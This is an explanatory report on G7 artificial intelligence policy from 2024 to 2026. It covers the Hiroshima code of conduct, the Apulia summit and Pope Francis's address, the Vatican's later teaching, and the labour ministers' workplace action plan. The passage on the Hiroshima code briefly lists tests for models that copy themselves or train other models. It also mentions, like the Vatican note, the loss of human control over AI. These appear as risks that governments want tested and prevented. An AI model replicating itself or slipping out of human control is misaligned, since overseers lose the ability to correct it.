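# The G7 and artificial intelligence under the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies, 2024–2026

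## How the G7 makes commitments and what it had agreed on AI by 2023

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The leaders meet once a year, and the presidency rotates among the seven countries each calendar year. G7 leaders made their first commitments on artificial intelligence at the Charlevoix summit in Canada in 2018. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the group agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most capable AI systems, which later presidencies built on. Italy added jobs and Africa to the agenda in 2024, and Canada added the uptake of AI by firms and public offices in 2025. By France's presidency in 2026, the leaders were discussing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and who outside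 the United States could use them.

### Members, presidency and negotiators

Six countries held the first summit at Rambouillet, in France, in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it for annexing Crimea. The seven countries produced about 45 percent of world output in 2025, according to *What Does the G7 Do?* by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The EU has participated fully since 1981 but is not counted among the seven. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent it.

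*France's action in the G7* (2025), published by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, describes the group as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The country holding the presidency finds the resources, organises the meetings, sets the priorities and decides which outsiders to invite. The G7 therefore has no permanent staff to track past commitments. For a list of past communiqués, the ministry refers readers to the University of Toronto, where an academic team, the G7 Research Group, archives the texts and grades members on whether they keep their commitments.

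Each leader has a personal negotiator, called a sherpa. In France the job goes to the president's diplomatic adviser, with a senior foreign ministry official as deputy, or sous-sherpa. Sherpas do most of the negotiating behind a summit's results, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*. For the June 2026 summit at Evian, they met at Versailles in January and at Aix-en-Provence in March, as listed in the calendar of the G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*.

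G7 ministers work in tracks, one for each field. The French presidency has seven in 2026: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs. Almost 60 working groups of officials operate under them. The digital track mainly handles AI, but finance and labour ministries, cybersecurity agencies and competition authorities also work on it.

Thirteen engagement groups outside government bring together business (Business 7), trade unions (Labour 7), think tanks, young people and others. They can lobby but have no vote. The technology industry's group issued a joint declaration, TECH7 (2026), backed by nine trade associations, on 28 May 2026, the day before the digital ministers adopted their own declaration in Paris. The ministers thanked the groups by name, but a text issued that late can hardly change the ministers' declaration, so any influence such groups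 have must come earlier, through contact with officials during the drafting.

### One promise, from proposal to paper

A 2025 commitment on small businesses illustrates how this works in practice and where a commitment can weaken.

A G7 commitment began with the presidency's choice of subject. Italy's presidency produced a report on what helps and hinders small firms in adopting AI, and Canada continued the theme by making AI adoption the centre of its own presidency. A presidency can also drop a subject. In 2024 Italy held the first G7 meeting of defence ministers, but Canada did not hold a second. John Kirton of the Toronto research group pointed this out in *G7 AI Governance* (2025) and thought it a mistake.

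Bargaining over the wording followed. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the leaders committed to "publish a common blueprint" for AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The annex to the same statement uses a weaker phrase, "intend to deliver", and describes its policy recommendations as ones that governments "can choose to implement". The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who wanted the softer wording.

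Published declarations sometimes show traces of the negotiations. Japan's communications ministry posted a copy of the G7 (2025) ministerial declaration from Montréal with line numbers and with square brackets around "the Republic of Korea", the invited guest. Negotiators use such brackets to mark wording they have not settled. The University of Toronto's copy of the G7 (2026) ministerial declaration from Paris has two stray closing brackets in a passage on energy systems, one after the word "affordable". They appear to be left over from a late disagreement about energy.

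Adoption is the next stage at which a promise can be weakened. The leaders had promised a common blueprint, and it was ready when the industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal in December 2025. But the final G7 (2025) declaration refers to "the Canadian Presidency launching" it. The ministers jointly issued a statement that, by their own description, "highlights a resource", so the members together recommended a Canadian blueprint instead of issuing a common one.

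The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with the permanent staff that the G7 lacks, often carries out the work. It prepared a discussion paper on AI adoption by SMEs for the Montréal meeting. In 2026 it worked with G7 officials on a tool that draws on the blueprint and helps small firms assess their readiness for AI. However, the G7 cannot give the OECD orders. The Montréal ministers, for example, went no further than to "encourage the OECD to explore opportunities" to help people understand what AI developers publish about their safety practices.

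Canada kept the promise, on any ordinary reading, because a blueprint exists and other work has used it. No member government had to adopt any of it, which is normal for the G7, whose texts have no legal force. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, calls summit commitments "politically binding". A government that ignores one risks some embarrassment in front of its peers, but no action by a court or regulator.

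### Consensus texts and chair's statements

A leaders' statement or ministerial declaration needs every member's consent, which is why such texts begin with "we". One firm objection is enough to weaken or remove a sentence. A chair's statement is weaker because the presidency issues it on its own authority to report a discussion, and the other members need not endorse its contents.

On AI, the French presidency produced a consensus text, the Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, and then only a chair's statement after the same ministers met online on 20 October. France had wanted the members to commit to a high-level group that would test frontier models and share information about their risks. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States would not join a joint statement with the other six members, according to a Politico Europe report relayed in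 UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*. France therefore published its own summary. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese press account by 春夏冬 (2026), describes the group as only one of several measures that members could consider.

A chair's statement is easily mistaken for an agreement. The day after the meeting, Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the G7 had agreed to strengthen cooperation. The chair's statement is good evidence of what ministers discussed and what France hoped for, but poor evidence that the United States or any other member had promised anything.

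A document's title does not always show whether it contains G7 commitments, because that depends on whether the members approved the text. Kirton, for example, describes the chair's summary from Kananaskis as "agreed" and counts commitments from it. A consensus text can also mention a chair's project without endorsing it. In Paris, the ministers only "note" the French presidency's overview of ways to make digital technology more resilient and less wasteful of resources.

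The summits have also changed form. CFR observes that neither Kananaskis nor Evian produced a single final communiqué, and that the leaders issued separate statements on separate subjects. This makes it easier to agree on something, but also easier to leave out an awkward subject, since there is no long document in which its absence would be noticeable.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The 2023 agreements came out of this same process fairly quickly. In May, the leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to hold discussions by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body. Their instructions did not mention a code of conduct. The OECD then wrote a report on the risks and opportunities that members saw, and the digital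 ministers took it up in the G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 7 September.

On 30 October the G7 leaders "welcomed" the finished guiding principles and code of conduct (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). They called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year, which the ministers did on 1 December. This Comprehensive Policy Framework consists of the OECD report, the principles, the code and some joint projects (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first policy package the G7's leaders had agreed on for steering AI towards human-centred design and individual rights.

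The 11 principles, in shortened form, call on developers to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and the uses for which they are suitable;
4. share information and report incidents, including to governments and researchers;
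5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where feasible;
8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
9. give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. advance international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the data that they use.

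In December the ministers extended the list, where relevant, to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy.

The code of conduct has the same 11 headings, with a few paragraphs of guidance under each. Its full title is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, and the guidance is where the severe risks appear. Under the first heading, developers should test their systems at several points, above all before release, in secure environments and with both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests should cover, "as appropriate":

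- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it easier for people outside governments to develop weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- a system's ability to control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- chain reactions that could harm an entire city or field of activity.

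The item on cyber capabilities adds that these may also be useful for defence, and so might be appropriate to include in a system. By 2026 this had become a practical question, because defenders and attackers could use the same models to find flaws. In 2023, loss of human control over a model appears mainly in the item about self-copying. The G7 named it explicitly only in later texts.

The sixth heading covers model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards. Developers should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

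The list is serious for an eight-page document from late 2023, and it already includes most of what worried ministers in 2026. The code is weaker on what developers must do after a test. It has a general rule against building or releasing systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights, but it contains no measure of "substantial", no level of capability at which stricter precautions begin, and no body to judge whether a developer has met the standard. A company could test whether its model helps with biological weapons, find that it gives some help, decide that its safeguards were good enough and release the model without clearly breaching the code.

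### What was missing at the end of 2023

The code provided no way to check whether developers followed it. In it, the governments promised only to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools and mechanisms. Five weeks later, in the work plan attached to the G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 1 December, they made much the same promise and handed the task to Italy's presidency. Ministers were still discussing how to monitor compliance when they met in Verona and Trento in March 2024, Arab News reported. The monitoring mechanism they eventually adopted, a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD, opened in February 2025.

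The rest of the work plan was to win more support abroad, urge more companies to sign up, continue the joint projects and launch a website listing committed organisations. The plan did not provide for governments to test models together or warn one another about dangerous ones, both of which France would ask for in 2026.

### Main meetings, 2024 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from Kirton, the French foreign ministry and the G7 Research Group. The summary of Evian follows The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, and the final entry comes from *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

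| Date | Meeting | Main business on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 March 2024 | Industry, technology and digital ministers, Verona and Trento | Next steps for the Hiroshima code |
| 13–14 June 2024 | Leaders, Apulia | Request for an action plan on AI at work; plan for a "brand" for developers that report under the code |
| 16–17 June 2025 | Leaders, Kananaskis | Statement on AI for Prosperity |
| 30–31 October 2025 | Energy and environment ministers, Toronto | Work plan on energy and AI |
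| 8–9 December 2025 | Industry, digital and technology ministers, Montréal | SME blueprint; AI in government |
| 29 May 2026 | Digital ministers, Paris | Declaration on secure AI, adoption, resources and the safety of minors |
| 15–17 June 2026 | Leaders, Evian | Study of frontier models' economic effects; talks on "trusted partners" for access to American models |
| 20 October 2026 | Digital ministers, online | Chair's statement on the security of frontier models |
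| December 2026 | Competition authorities, hosted by France | Summit on key inputs into AI |

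## The 2024 Apulia summit and Pope Francis's address on AI

Work on the Hiroshima code was unfinished when Italy took over the presidency in January 2024. The leaders met in June at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in the southern region of Apulia, and issued their communiqué on 14 June. That afternoon Pope Francis, the first pope to attend a G7 summit, addressed them on artificial intelligence. He asked for a ban on weapons that select targets without human intervention, but the leaders did not adopt one.

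### The AI passages of the communiqué

The G7 communiqué has a section of about two pages on AI, science and technology. Much of its text on AI continued earlier work, and only a few sentences assigned a task to a particular person or body.

The leaders promised to "step up our efforts" to make their rules for AI more interoperable, meaning compatible enough that a company can reuse in one country much of the work it has done to comply in another. The wording implies that this work had already begun. The members' approaches differed widely in 2024, when the EU was introducing a binding AI Act and the United States relied largely on voluntary commitments by companies. The leaders accepted that approaches "may vary" and agreed to consult regularly and share best practices. They gave the task to all the member governments together and set no deadline.

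The leaders committed to "deepening coordination" between national AI institutes, which are government teams that test advanced models and study the risks. Such institutes hardly existed before Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. The coordination was meant to help them work towards a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards. The commitment did not include joint tests or any duty to warn another member about a dangerous model.

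The new "brand" would be a label for organisations that take part in the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. The G7 was about to pilot the questionnaire with the OECD. A company would earn the label by reporting on its safety practices, however good or bad those practices were. The leaders promised only to "work towards developing" the label and did not say who should design it.

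In the section's clearest instruction, which was also new, the leaders asked their labour ministers to write an action plan on AI in the workplace, covering decent work, workers' rights and retraining.

The leaders wanted to close digital divides and help poorer countries share in the benefits of AI. The only new institution was the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a project of the Italian presidency and the United Nations Development Programme that the other leaders welcomed. The G7 leaders also promised to cooperate to help small firms adopt AI, and encouraged their competition authorities to watch the AI industry.

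The passage on military AI requires the least of the members. The leaders recognised the need for a framework for responsible use and encouraged more states to endorse two non-binding texts from 2023, an American-led political declaration and the call to action from REAIM, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI. The encouragement was directed at states that had not yet endorsed them.

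The leaders used firmer language on courts, agreeing that AI systems "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges". They also gave a new group of justice officials, the Venice Justice Group, a coordinating role on AI and other challenges.

The leaders supported the Hiroshima code and wanted companies to report on it, but the AI section mentions none of the severe risks that the code lists and was meant to prevent.

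### Why Italy invited the Pope

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, announced on 26 April 2024 that Francis would join the working session on AI, an "outreach" session open to invited countries as well as members. In the announcement (Italian government, *G7*, 2024), she linked the invitation to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles the Vatican launched in 2020. She wanted to bring that work to the other leaders' attention, and predicted that the Pope's presence would make "a decisive contribution" to a regulatory, ethical and cultural framework for AI.

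Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised the Pope on the ethics of technology, had also become head of an Italian government commission on AI in January, according to IHU (2024), a Brazilian Catholic institute. Before the summit, Benanti told CNN that Francis cared most about how new technology affects the way people live together, including inequality and fake news (quoted in Rogelberg, 2024, *Pope Francis becomes the first of his title to attend the G7*).

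Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the broadcaster NPR that Italy was also looking for new signatories to the Rome Call (Shivaram, 2024). The dates fit his account, since Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, signed the Call two days before Meloni's announcement (Holy See Press Office, 2024).

Francis had his own reasons to accept. He had called for an international treaty on AI and devoted his annual peace message for 2024 to the subject, according to *Pope to bring his call for ethical artificial intelligence to G7 summit*, an Associated Press report published by KTVZ. A famous AI-generated image had also shown him in a white puffer coat, and many people mistook it for a photograph.

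### Francis's argument

*Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Holy See Press Office, 2024) contains the text Francis prepared for the session. He began from the claim that AI is "above all else a tool", whose benefits and harms depend on its use. His example was the flint knife, which early humans used both to cut hides for clothing and to kill one another. But he argued that a knife stays under its user's control, while an AI system can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow this, make choices independently of any person.

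Later in the address, Francis argued that no innovation is neutral, because every technology enables some people to act, prevents others from acting, and carries the worldview of its inventors. This is hard to reconcile with his starting point, because good use alone will not fix a system that favours certain people by design. Francis seems to have seen this, because he also wanted developers to build ethics into algorithms, an idea he called "algor-ethics".

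The address centres on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which Francis said requires practical judgement and a kind of wisdom that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. He concluded that decisions must always remain with people, and that human dignity depends on "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make.

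Francis did not explain how much human control is proper. This matters because an official who approves whatever the software recommends makes the decision only formally. Francis recognised this danger in his main example, programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. Such a program estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, based on the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments. It may also use ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis warned that, in practice, judges sometimes leave the final decision about a person's future to the machine.

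Francis had two objections to these predictions. First, the categories of data can introduce prejudice, so that a prisoner's ethnic group, or a parking fine left unpaid years earlier, affects the chance of going home. Second, people change, sometimes surprisingly, and he thought a machine could not take this into account. Developers can in principle reduce the prejudice by changing the data and the method. Better data would not fully answer the second objection, because any such forecast uses a person's past to predict their future. But judges also rely on a prisoner's record, and Francis did not compare their mistakes with the software's.

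His explanation of generative AI was weaker. He told the leaders that it searches large stores of data and rearranges what it finds, without developing new analyses or concepts. In fact, a language model produces text from patterns it learned in training and need not search for anything, and the claim that such systems develop nothing new has become harder to defend. His worry about education is still reasonable, because students who repeatedly meet the same notion in fluent prose may come to accept it through repetition, however the text was produced.

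Francis urged the leaders to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and "ultimately ban their use". "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he wrote. In his view, the first step was a real commitment to more human control.

Francis also gave politicians the much broader task of creating the conditions for good use of AI, though he held everyone responsible for using it well. He feared that AI would strengthen what he called the "technocratic paradigm", in which societies recognise only truths they can express in numbers. He wanted a "healthy politics" that puts the long-term common good above immediate interests. Because he proposed no law or agency and did not repeat his earlier call for a treaty, the weapons ban was the only request precise enough for a government to accept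 or refuse.

### What the leaders took up

Meloni thanked Francis for words that were "clearly an inspiration for each of us", according to ANSA's *Your words are an inspiration to all Meloni tells pope* (2024). In the communiqué, the leaders thanked him in one sentence for his presence and contribution. Its AI section mentions neither him nor the Rome Call, although Meloni had wanted to present the Call to her colleagues.

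The G7 (2024) summary of the outreach session is warmer, crediting Francis with an intervention that "enriched and steered the discussion". The leaders then stressed a human-centric AI that is transparent and respects workers' and human rights. They wanted to close digital divides and acknowledged that unbridled AI could disrupt the labour market and the social fabric. These themes overlap with Francis's address, which raised inequality between rich and poor countries, but they were on Italy's agenda before he arrived. Meloni's April announcement had already called for AI that was "both human-centred and human-controlled".

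The sentence about judges comes closest to the Pope's argument, because it protects human decisions in the setting he used as his example. It is still poor evidence of his influence, since officials negotiate such texts over months and Francis joined the session at 14:55 on the day the communiqué came out. More likely, the Italian government and the Vatican had similar concerns about courts.

The leaders did not take up Francis's call to ban one class of weapons. The session summary does not mention military AI. The communiqué's military passage assumes that states will use AI in war and should do so responsibly, in line with international humanitarian law. A government could endorse both REAIM texts and keep developing weapons that Francis wanted to prohibit.

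Francis applied his principle of human control to all decisions about people's lives, but in the AI section the leaders expressly protected human decision-making only for judges. They asked for workers to have skills, rights and a say through their organisations, but did not promise that a person would make the final decision on hiring, credit or welfare.

### The Rome Call and its signatories

The Vatican had been talking to technology companies for years before Apulia. Church leaders met executives from Google, LinkedIn and other firms in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, which dates back nearly a decade, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

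The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, conceived the Rome Call. Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry endorsed it on 28 February 2020. Francis later set up the RenAIssance Foundation to promote it. The Roya Institute, which signed it in January 2026, lists the Call's six principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, fairness, reliability, and security and privacy.

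Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023, according to the RenAIssance Foundation. Representatives of other world religions met to discuss the Call in Hiroshima in 2024, according to IBM. The business software company Salesforce signed in October 2025, according to Moretti's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

On that occasion, the RenAIssance Foundation singled out the technology companies Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier signatories. It did not name OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which make the leading American frontier models. The commitments are voluntary, and a principle as general as "responsibility" would be hard for a company to break. In this respect the Call is weaker than the Hiroshima code, which at least describes tests that a developer should run.

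### From *Antiqua et Nova* to Leo XIV

In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI addressed to bishops, teachers and parents. The note quotes the Apulia address on the difference between choosing and deciding and on banning autonomous weapons. Filipović, a German ethicist at the University of Vienna, reads it as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said.

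The note goes further than the speech in defining intelligence. In the Vatican's account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and develops through a body, relationships and a lived history. People use it to seek truth as well as to complete tasks. AI only performs tasks, however well, so the Vatican regards it as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. This view reflects a moral concern that if people define intelligence by the work it can do, they may start to value one another in the same way and think less of someone who is ill, old or unconscious.

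The note is more practical about responsibility than Francis had been. It says that human decision-makers should bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that someone should be accountable at each stage. Regulation should hold companies and other legal entities accountable for their use of AI and its consequences. These are still principles, but legislators could turn them into liability rules.

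The Vatican's note also discusses severe risks, which the leaders had left out of their AI section. It warns that people may become less able to control AI models as the models learn more independently. It says the existential risk that some researchers see in AI weapons, which could threaten entire regions or humanity itself, "demands serious attention". But it calls the misuse of AI by malicious people "more immediate and pressing".

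Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, called AI humanity's biggest challenge within days of his election, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). His first encyclical, the most prominent kind of papal teaching letter, is about AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which responded to the industrial revolution (Axios, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity*, 2026). The Vatican released the new encyclical on 25 May, four days before the G7's digital ministers adopted their declaration in Paris.

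Leo's demands are stronger than those in Francis's address. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) reported that Leo called for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good before profit. According to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he also wants to "disarm" AI, that is, to free it from military and economic competition, place AI companies under stricter national and international rules, and give communities a part in shaping the technology. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical in the Vatican.

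### Whether papal appeals affect policy

Supporters of such appeals point to the Pope's unusual position. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who had contributed to a Vatican report on AI, told Shivaram that moral authority is "the only thing he really has". Green meant this partly as a strength. A pope has no AI industry to promote and no voters to satisfy, so he can raise a subject that governments would rather avoid, as Francis did with weapons. The Vatican can also pursue an issue for longer than a G7 presidency, which lasts a year. It kept up its work on the Rome Call across two papacies.

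Allen gave Shivaram a more concrete reason to take non-binding texts seriously. He argued that they prepare the way for law, and pointed out that much of the Hiroshima language had ended up in the EU's AI Act. But governments negotiated the Hiroshima text among themselves, so his example shows that voluntary principles can become law when officials already support them. It is weaker evidence that an appeal from outside government can have the same effect.

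The Vatican can bring people together. Microsoft and IBM signed its principles, and a co-founder of a leading AI company came to hear and discuss a letter demanding stricter rules for companies like his. But attending and signing require little of a company. They would count for more if a signatory had cancelled a product or accepted an outside audit because of the Rome Call.

Sceptics can point to the lack of public pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) compared Apulia with the 2005 summit at Gleneagles in Scotland, which followed a London concert against African poverty that drew more than a million people. John Kirton, of the Toronto research group, told the newspaper that some consider Gleneagles one of the most successful summits. No comparable movement was pressing leaders on AI in 2024, so they could praise the Pope's speech and ignore its main request with little political risk.

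The evidence from Apulia favours the sceptics. Francis made one precise request to the leaders in person, about autonomous weapons, but nothing in the AI section of their communiqué would restrict such weapons. Italy had already chosen the themes on which the leaders agreed with him. Leo's encyclical sets governments a more demanding standard, with binding rules on companies, at a time when the United States has declined even a joint statement on frontier models.

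## The 2024 action plan on AI in the workplace

On 13 September 2024, in Cagliari, Sardinia, the labour ministers adopted the action plan that the leaders had requested at Apulia three months earlier. Its full title is "G7 Action Plan for a human-centered development and use of safe ...". The plan lists a broad range of policies for governments to consider, from retraining to limits on the use of workers' data, but it creates no duties for employers. The ministers' later work on AI has dealt mostly with training.

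### From Apulia to Cagliari

Before the summit, Meloni met representatives of Italian, European and international union organisations, who gave her a statement of recommendations for the leaders, according to the Italian Government. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders asked for "concrete actions" and wanted AI to both raise productivity and protect decent work.

The request received little attention amid coverage of Ukraine and abortion rights, according to Science|Business' *G7 leaders order action plan how AI could affect global jobs*, which also pointed out that ministers of OECD countries had commissioned a similar plan. In *G7 focuses on threats to peace and security*, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) announced that unions would go to Cagliari to make sure they were fully involved in drawing up the plan.

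The ministers met there on 12 and 13 September with the OECD, employers, unions and the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. They attached the plan as an annex to their declaration, *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). The declaration calls it a plan for the "adoption" of AI, but the annex uses "development and use". Later G7 texts use both names.

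### What the members promised

In the declaration, the ministers "agree on" the plan and say they "will work to advance" it. In the official G7 text, the annex has six lists of measures, each beginning with the words "Actions to consider". A government could therefore comply with the lists by considering all the measures, even if it then rejected them.

Some of the measures are nevertheless quite specific. The table groups them by subject and gives an example of how a government could carry them out. Most of the examples come from the G7's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* (2025), which the ILO and the OECD compiled from members' answers to a questionnaire. "Algorithmic management" means software that assigns, monitors or rates work.

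| Subject | Measures to consider | Main verbs | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and training | Identify skill gaps; retrain workers in mid-career; offer short AI courses to jobseekers | "Addressing", "facilitating" | Pay part of the cost of AI courses, as Japan does |
| Job quality and job loss | Support and retrain people whose work AI disrupts; favour tools that improve jobs | "Providing" for support, "encouraging" for tools | Fund retraining after mass lay-offs, as Canada does |
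| Safety and health | Enforce existing law, including on mental health; promote risk assessments and audits | "Ensuring" for enforcement, "considering" for penalties | Require firms to assess risks such as mental overload, as France does |
| Workers' rights and privacy | Protect labour rights; enforce privacy law and fill any gaps in it | "Ensuring" for rights, "fostering" for privacy | Pass a law on employees' data, as Germany plans to |
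| Algorithmic management | Have employers disclose and explain their use of AI; provide human oversight and redress | "Encouraging", "promoting" | Give workers a legal right to an explanation |
| Equality | Write guidelines on disadvantaged groups for AI in hiring; diversify the developers | "Developing", "encouraging" | Apply equality law to AI in hiring, as Britain does |
| Collective bargaining | Consult workers before adopting AI; support bargaining over its use | "Promoting" | Require firms to consult staff representatives first, as France does |

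The plan's strongest wording mostly concerns existing laws. Ministers spoke of "ensuring" that employers obey current labour and safety law, and of giving labour inspectors effective sanctions. They only encouraged measures that would place a new duty on employers, such as telling staff that software is rating them. Differences between the members' laws probably explain much of this, since the United States would have had to pass a new law to keep a firm promise.

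The plan sets no deadlines, budgets or targets, so a government could claim to have improved access to training after opening a single course.

The plan makes a few firmer statements before its lists. It says employers "should retain the responsibility" for decisions about employment, even when an AI system made them. The ministers also addressed the people who label and check AI training data, many of whom work in poorer countries. According to the plan, AI companies' responsibilities to these workers include providing well-paid jobs in which they can exercise their labour rights. The corresponding measure is much vaguer and calls for cooperation between rich and poor countries to spread the benefits.

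### An example: a warehouse that schedules staff by algorithm

Suppose a company installs software in a warehouse. The software forecasts orders, draws up the weekly shifts, sets an hourly target for each picker (a worker who collects items from the shelves) and ranks the pickers by speed. Those near the bottom get fewer shifts. One picker is slow because she has hurt her back, but the software has no record of the injury.

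Much of the plan would apply to her. If her government put all of it into practice:

- the company would consult the workers before installing the software, and assess its effects on their safety and rights;
- it would tell them that software sets their shifts, and explain the ranking to anyone who asked;
- it would collect data only for legitimate purposes, so it could use scanner records to plan the work but not to find out who was organising a union;
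- a person would oversee decisions that affect the workers' safety or rights, and the picker would know how to complain;
- labour inspectors would check whether the hourly targets were causing injuries or stress, using existing safety law.

She would then have a fair chance of learning why she had lost shifts and of getting them back. The company could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In an OECD survey by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, which the compendium cites, 28 percent of managers said it was unclear who was accountable when such tools made a wrong decision.

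But the software would probably stay, and the targets might too. The plan includes no minimum notice for shifts, no limit on the pace of work and no ban on cutting someone's hours automatically. Workers would have a right to give their views but no veto. If her government did nothing, the company would not have to change anything.

Her position therefore depends mainly on national and European law. In France, the company must consult employee representatives before it introduces technology that could significantly affect working conditions. German works councils, which employees elect, have similar rights. The EU's AI Act classifies AI for managing workers as high-risk and requires risk assessment, transparency and human oversight. In Britain, according to the G7 compendium, she could challenge a decision that significantly affected her and ask for a human to intervene, but only if software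 had made the decision alone. A company could avoid that rule by having a manager genuinely review each week's shifts. The compendium's American entry, by contrast, stresses the need to avoid burdensome regulation of AI.

The EU's directive on algorithmic management covers people who work through online platforms, such as delivery riders, but not ordinary warehouse employees. In late 2025 the European Parliament called for a dedicated proposal on algorithmic management at work, according to *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026).

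A draft resolution for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses firmer wording. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) proposes that no automated system should by itself make a seriously harmful decision about someone's hiring, pay, duties or dismissal. Everyone affected would have a right to a comprehensible explanation, access to a qualified human and a legal remedy. The resolution would not bind governments either, but it is specific enough for a government that accepted it to turn into law.

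### The evidence on AI and jobs

The plan contains no statistics. The ministers wrote that there was "limited evidence of a net negative impact" on total employment so far, and expected AI to transform many jobs. The only study they cited is the OECD's 2023 survey of employers and workers by Lane, Williams and Broecke, which found better results for workers in firms that consult them about AI.

About 80 percent of the workers in that survey who used AI said it had improved their performance, and 8 percent said it had made it worse. In finance and manufacturing, 63 percent enjoyed their work more and 56 percent thought AI had improved their physical health and safety. These results are good, but they come only from people who use AI at work, which leaves out anyone who has already lost a job to it. The finding about consultation is also weaker than it looks, because firms that consult their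 staff may be better employers in other ways.

The best-known OECD estimate from before the plan is that 27 percent of employment in its member countries is in occupations at high risk of automation by any technology, including robots. The ILO's newer estimate, which the compendium reports, covers only generative AI and only the G7. It classes 6.5 percent of jobs, or 25 million, as highly exposed, meaning that AI could automate most of their tasks. AI is likely to transform another 28 percent, or 109 million jobs, without replacing most of the work. Both estimates describe what technology could do to existing tasks and don't forecast unemployment, which also depends on costs, demand and whether firms use the technology. In 2024, 40 percent of large firms in OECD countries used AI, but only 12 percent of firms with 10 to 49 employees did.

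By 2026, economists had data on employment as well as forecasts. Total employment in OECD countries had reached a record, according to DevelopmentAid's *OECD job markets stay strong as real wages lag behind* (2026). Outsource Accelerator reported that the OECD had found no sign of widespread displacement by AI at the industry level, and that vacancies had grown faster in industries more exposed to AI. The OECD also said in its 2026 employment outlook that AI might have contributed to strong productivity growth in the United States.

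Young people are the exception. Outsource Accelerator's account of the OECD findings reports rising unemployment among workers aged 20 to 30 in roles exposed to AI. The European Parliament's report warned that AI could phase out some entry-level jobs. Industry-wide figures can hide this, because a growing firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

The plan offers people at the start of their careers little beyond apprenticeships. Its training section singles out low-skilled workers, older workers and staff of small firms. This focus was reasonable in 2024, when most concern was about workers who already had jobs, but it now looks like the part of the plan most in need of revision.

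### What business and labour agreed on

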